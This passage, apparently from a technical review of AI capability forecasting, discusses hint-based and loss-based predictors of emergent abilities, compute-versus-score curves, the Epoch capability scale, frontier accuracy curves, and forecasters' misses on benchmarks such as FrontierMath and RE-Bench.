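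The standard fit is a weak baseline, however. On four of the five pairs of model family and benchmark in the main results, predicting zero for the largest model would have missed by about 11, 12, 23 and 26 points. A median error of 4.3 is still clearly better than that, but the improvement is smaller than the one over the standard fit's 21.

The main results also leave out pairs in which every model scored zero on the original test, or every model scored above zero. Van Adrichem and colleagues put three other pairs in an appendix: Qwen3 on AIME, and Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 on HLE. They consider prediction trivial when all the models score zero, but a forecaster doesn't know in advance that the next model will also score zero. The Qwen2.5 models scored 2% to 3% on HLE at every size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Such cases test whether a method predicts a rise that doesn't happen, an error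 that matters to a safety team as much as failing to predict a real rise.

Only Delphi tests forecasting from training compute with a single recipe. For the Qwen and Gemma families, the law uses the number of parameters instead, and the developers may have trained each size differently. The evidence for a long forecast from compute therefore comes from one suite and one benchmark.

Logit mixing has further problems outside Delphi. Most of the finished families had no suitable outside teacher with the same tokenizer, so van Adrichem and colleagues used the second-largest model in each family. These teachers sometimes mentioned the hint in their solutions, and the forecasts were generally poor. Among Qwen2.5 models, smaller ones scored higher than larger ones at some hint levels, because their weaker preferences let the teacher determine the output more often. Rescaling the teacher's logits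 reduced the error for the 32-billion-parameter model from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the researchers chose this fix after seeing the problem.

Hints can also help rank weak models. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven models that scored below 1% on AIME and seven that scored 1.7% to 3.0% on HLE. One attempt per problem with truncation ranked them about as well as five or six attempts without hints. Ranking by the loss on reference solutions did worse, with a Kendall correlation of 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on HLE. However, the right order on HLE was unclear, because ranking the models by average accuracy and by success within 50 attempts gave almost unrelated orders.

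Fine-tuning can also raise the accuracy of small models that score near zero. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) fine-tunes models on varying amounts of task data and measures how the amount shifts the loss at which accuracy starts to rise. Extrapolating that shift back to very little data predicts the loss at which accuracy would start to rise with only a few examples in the prompt. The method requires suitable training data for the task and many extra training runs.

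### Long agent tasks

Repeated sampling can be expensive in agent tasks, where a model takes many steps with tools, such as searching files, editing code and running tests. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. They suggest replaying part of a successful attempt as a hint and letting the model finish, but they haven't tested this.

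Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, tried something similar on programming tasks. They tested base models, which have had no post-training and usually can't operate the tools well enough to complete a task. The researchers replayed successful attempts by stronger models and ran the tests after each code change to find the decisive step, the first one after which the program passed. They gave each base model everything before that step and measured either its bits per byte on the successful action or its chance of writing its own working fix.

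These scores were compared, across ten base models, with the accuracy of the post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. When the attempts came from another benchmark, bits per byte on the decisive step had a Spearman correlation of 0.964 with that accuracy. Averaging over every step gave 0.915, and ordinary HumanEval scores gave −0.394. With 16 attempts to write a fix, the correlation was 0.952, or 0.988 when the starting points came from SWE-bench Verified itself.

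The loss on a correct action can therefore be a good guide even on long tasks, if the measurement focuses on the action that solves the problem. But with only ten models, a few changes in rank account for the difference between 0.964 and 0.915. The test also starts after the stronger model has explored the code and done much of the work. Yu and colleagues rank existing models and don't forecast accuracy from compute. Their method needs at least one successful attempt at each task, so it can't use tasks that no available agent has solved.

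## What outside forecasters can learn from compute and published scores

The makers of closed models such as GPT-5 usually share the models' text but not their probabilities, so outside analysts can't measure the models' loss on correct answers. They have to work with published benchmark scores, release dates and estimates of training compute.

Outside forecasters often lack even a compute estimate. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compiled the public record for 62 models up to August 2026. All 35 models with public weights had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed models had none, including every closed model in the sample released in 2026. Costa wanted to compare compute with time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. The research group METR had published time horizons for 26 of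 the closed models and none of the open ones, so only seven models had both numbers. The sample isn't a complete list of releases, and the gaps in the data aren't random, because they depend on what developers choose to disclose.

Tests also change. METR revised its set of tasks, and Costa compared results for seven models measured on both versions. A doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one. An analyst who joined the two series without adjusting for this difference would see progress speed up where they meet.

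### Why models with equal compute score differently

Public models differ in many ways besides compute, unlike the models in one developer's ladder, and each difference adds scatter to a plot of accuracy against compute.

As algorithms improve, models need less training compute to reach a given level of capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that the compute needed falls about sixfold each year, though their estimates ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold one. They also note that GPT-5, released about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute.

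An estimate of a model's training compute can leave out compute that the model benefits from through its training data. A developer may train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation, or on text that another model generated. Ho and colleagues removed models known to be distilled from their main analysis of algorithms, but developers often don't disclose how they made a model.

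Post-training can raise scores a lot while adding little or nothing to the published compute figure, which often covers only the first stage of training. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, because they write out long chains of reasoning first. Plots of benchmark scores against training compute usually leave out both kinds of compute.

A model's benchmark score also depends on the prompt and the software around the model, especially for agents. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a few simple tools, and it solved about 33% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified. The best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

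Contamination, where test questions appear in training data, can raise a score without any gain in ability. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for it by checking whether models released after the 2025 AIME competition did better on it than their scores on an older maths test would predict. Across 90 models the difference was positive, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15), so modest contamination remains possible.

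### S-curves across many developers' models

Despite this scatter, average scores follow compute to some extent. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2023) reports an early back-test on 36 models of 11 designs, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Owen estimated each model's validation loss from its number of parameters and training tokens, using a formula like L(N, D). He then converted that loss into "scaled compute", the least compute that could reach the same loss with the best split between model size and data.

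For example, Bhagia and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter target model took 1.6 × 10²³ operations to train. Using the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, its scaled compute is about 5.6 × 10²², because a larger model trained on less text could have reached the same loss with about a third of the operations. This adjustment makes small, heavily trained models easier to compare with others. But the loss is calculated from a formula, not measured, so it can't reflect the quality of a developer's data or methods.

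Owen fitted S-curves to the smaller models' scores and used them to predict the scores of the larger models. For average scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU, the mean absolute error was 6 percentage points when extrapolating over a tenfold increase in compute, and it grew with larger extrapolations. Individual tasks were harder to predict. Errors were below 10% on more than half of them but much larger on some, particularly multiple-choice tasks. The curves still beat a baseline that predicted each task's average score. As with ladders of small models, the predictions were poor when all the available models were on the flat part of the curve.

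Epoch AI later plotted newer models on two harder tests. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) reports that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ operations struggled to beat chance on GPQA Diamond, a selection of graduate-level science questions. Some did worse than chance because they misunderstood the question format. Above 10²⁴, accuracy rose by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH set, it rose by about 17 points, but with much more scatter.

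At these slopes, a twofold error in an analyst's compute estimate moves the expected score by 3.6 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.1 points on MATH Level 5. Differences in algorithms can matter more. If a year of algorithmic progress is worth a sixfold increase in compute on GPQA Diamond, two models with the same compute released a year apart would differ by about 9 points. Denain found newer models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, scoring above older ones with equal compute. The plots leave out many of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, because they lack compute estimates.

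### A shared capability scale

A single benchmark can't follow progress for long, because weak models all score near the floor and strong ones near the ceiling. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore combined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

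The formula resembles the one in item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. It doesn't use compute or release dates. A program finds the values that best match 1,324 published scores from 179 models, and forecasters can then compare two models even if nobody has tested them on the same benchmark.

The table applies the formula to an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4. The capabilities are Ho and colleagues' estimates.

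| Model | Capability | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 5% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 16% |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 51% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 65% |

On this benchmark alone, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would be hard to distinguish from noise. It is visible on easier benchmarks, so the combined scale can partly substitute for the loss measurements a developer makes on its own series of models trained with increasing compute.

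Ho and colleagues tested the formula by cross-validation, repeatedly hiding a tenth of the data and predicting it from the rest. The mean squared error was 0.0098, which corresponds to a typical error of about 10 percentage points. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100% did just as well, so the data don't favour the S-curve. The test measures how well the formula fills gaps in a table of known models, whereas a forecaster has no scores for a future model and must first predict its capability.

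For that step, Ho and colleagues extended a straight line through the capabilities of record-setting models, which had risen by 0.55 units a year. When they used only the models available at the start of September 2024, the line was slightly too low for the following year. They had chosen that date, just before reasoning models appeared, as the hardest case. They also searched for a change in the growth rate and dated it to April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year.

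Something similar may have happened again. Epoch AI keeps a live version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, in different units. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

A single number also doesn't capture differences in what models are good at. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the index, but the lowest is 0.46. These correlations are somewhat inflated because each benchmark contributes to the index.

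When few models have scored well on a new benchmark, most of the data lie on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the formula then tends to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty. It is therefore likely to forecast scores that are too low on the hardest new tests.

Relating the scale to compute requires care because newer models tend to use both more compute and better methods. Within three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe, capability rose by an average of 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or 0.39 units for a tenfold increase. Across all models with compute estimates, the slope was 0.22, about 30% steeper, because it included some of the gains from better algorithms. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found the same overlap in a statistical analysis of benchmark scores. Its main capability factor closely followed release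 date, and after adjusting for date, compute explained no more of the factor.

The steeper slope may still give good forecasts as long as compute and algorithms keep advancing together as they have. It would give misleading forecasts of what would happen if compute stopped growing, or of what a model of a fixed size could do in two years.

### Forecasts through a capability scale

Pimpale and colleagues tested whether a shared scale of model ability improves forecasts of the best models' benchmark scores. They compared forecasting scores directly from compute or release date with a two-step method, which first forecasts a model's position on the scale and then uses that position to forecast its score. They tried two scales. One was the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The other was the Elo rating from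 Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers.

For the two-step forecasts, they fitted a straight line to predict the scale from compute or date, using only record-setting models. They then fitted an S-curve to predict each benchmark score from the scale. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted the curves to the earlier groups and predicted the next. The table gives the root-mean-square errors on record-setting models, in percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks.

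| Scale in between | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Using an intermediate scale improved forecasts based on release date. For forecasts based on compute, the principal component helped a little and the Elo rating made them much worse. Small differences in the table mean little because each group had few record-setting models and some test periods lasted only two months.

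For their actual predictions, Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo rating, the second-best combination. Both are public for almost every leading model, while training compute no longer is. Forecasting from release dates means assuming that spending, algorithms and everything else will keep advancing at the recent pace.

The forecasts for January 2026 came out in early 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives scores from the end of 2025 to compare them with. It also gives the median predictions of 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey. Cybench consists of cybersecurity problems, and RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research tasks on which human experts score 1.

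| Benchmark | Fitted forecast | Survey median | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The fitted curves did about as well as the survey on the first two benchmarks and much worse on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they didn't allow for reasoning models, and that nobody had tried hard to get good results on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench score also comes from only five of the seven tasks. Their central estimate was that models would reach a score of 1 in December 2026, about a year later than they did. The 95% interval, from August 2025 to May 2033, included the right date but was too wide to be much use for planning.

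The first two fitted forecasts assume the best publicly known agent software. With the simple tools, the forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was 54%, or 33 points lower. That difference is far larger than the final error of 6 points.

### The accuracy attainable with a given budget

Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve near the upper edge of models' scores, rather than through the average, to estimate what accuracy a developer could reach with a given amount of compute and good post-training. They used about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and another 2,400 that they tested themselves, nearly all with public weights. The curve plots accuracy against the compute used to pretrain the base model.

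The curve is S-shaped in the logarithm of compute. The fitting program penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so about 98% of models lie below the curve. At 10²⁴ operations, the attainable accuracy was 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA.

Zhang and colleagues tested the curves by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next, up to March 2025. The average calibration error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. This error is the gap between the share of newer models below the curve and the intended 98%, not the error in predicted accuracy. Even a useless curve set at 100% accuracy would have an error of only 2 points, because every model would lie on or below it.

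The penalty used for fitting is a better test, because it also rises when the curve is needlessly high. On the newer models it averaged 0.0049 for the S-curve and 0.0062 for the flat line, so knowing the compute reduced the penalty by about a fifth. The useless curve at 100% would get about 0.012 if the models averaged 40%. The test covered only amounts of compute found in both periods, so it shows how well the curves still fit after a few months but not whether they extrapolate to larger models.

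On four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the share of models below the curve stayed within 2 points of the target. On MATH Level 5, the attainable score for a given amount of compute kept rising. A separate estimate based on model size and date has the attainable MATH Level 5 score for a 13-billion-parameter model rising from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Newer models of that size have probably trained on more text, so some of the gain came from extra compute. But a 13-billion-parameter model needs about 13 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁴ operations, a plausible amount for a recent model, and the MATH Level 5 curve gives only 54% for that much compute. An outside forecaster who relied on the curve would probably greatly underestimate what a maths model could do.

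### A forecast for FrontierMath

One of the largest recent forecasting misses was also in maths. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems with answers that software can check. The writer Benjamin Todd joined LEAP, a panel that forecasts AI progress, in August 2025 and then predicted that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Most other forecasters had predicted even lower scores than he did.

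Todd based this forecast on judgement rather than a fitted compute law. He describes his forecasts for the panel as rushed and gives no formula linking FrontierMath scores to training compute, so the miss isn't evidence against methods that extrapolate accuracy from compute.

Todd gives two main reasons why his forecasts of progress were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had often forecast a pace halfway between the old one and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. The formula for the capability scale implies much the same, because equal gains in capability add equal amounts to the logarithm of the odds of success. Going from 2% to 4% adds 0.71, going from 10% to 20% adds 0.81, and going from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20.

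Using log-odds would have helped, but the forecast would still have depended on the starting score. Epoch AI's analysis of the AI Digest survey gives two starting scores for 2025: 2%, and 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The score at the end of the year was 40.7%. If log-odds had kept rising at their 2025 pace for another nine months, the score in September 2026 would have been 91% with the lower starting score and 55% with the higher one.
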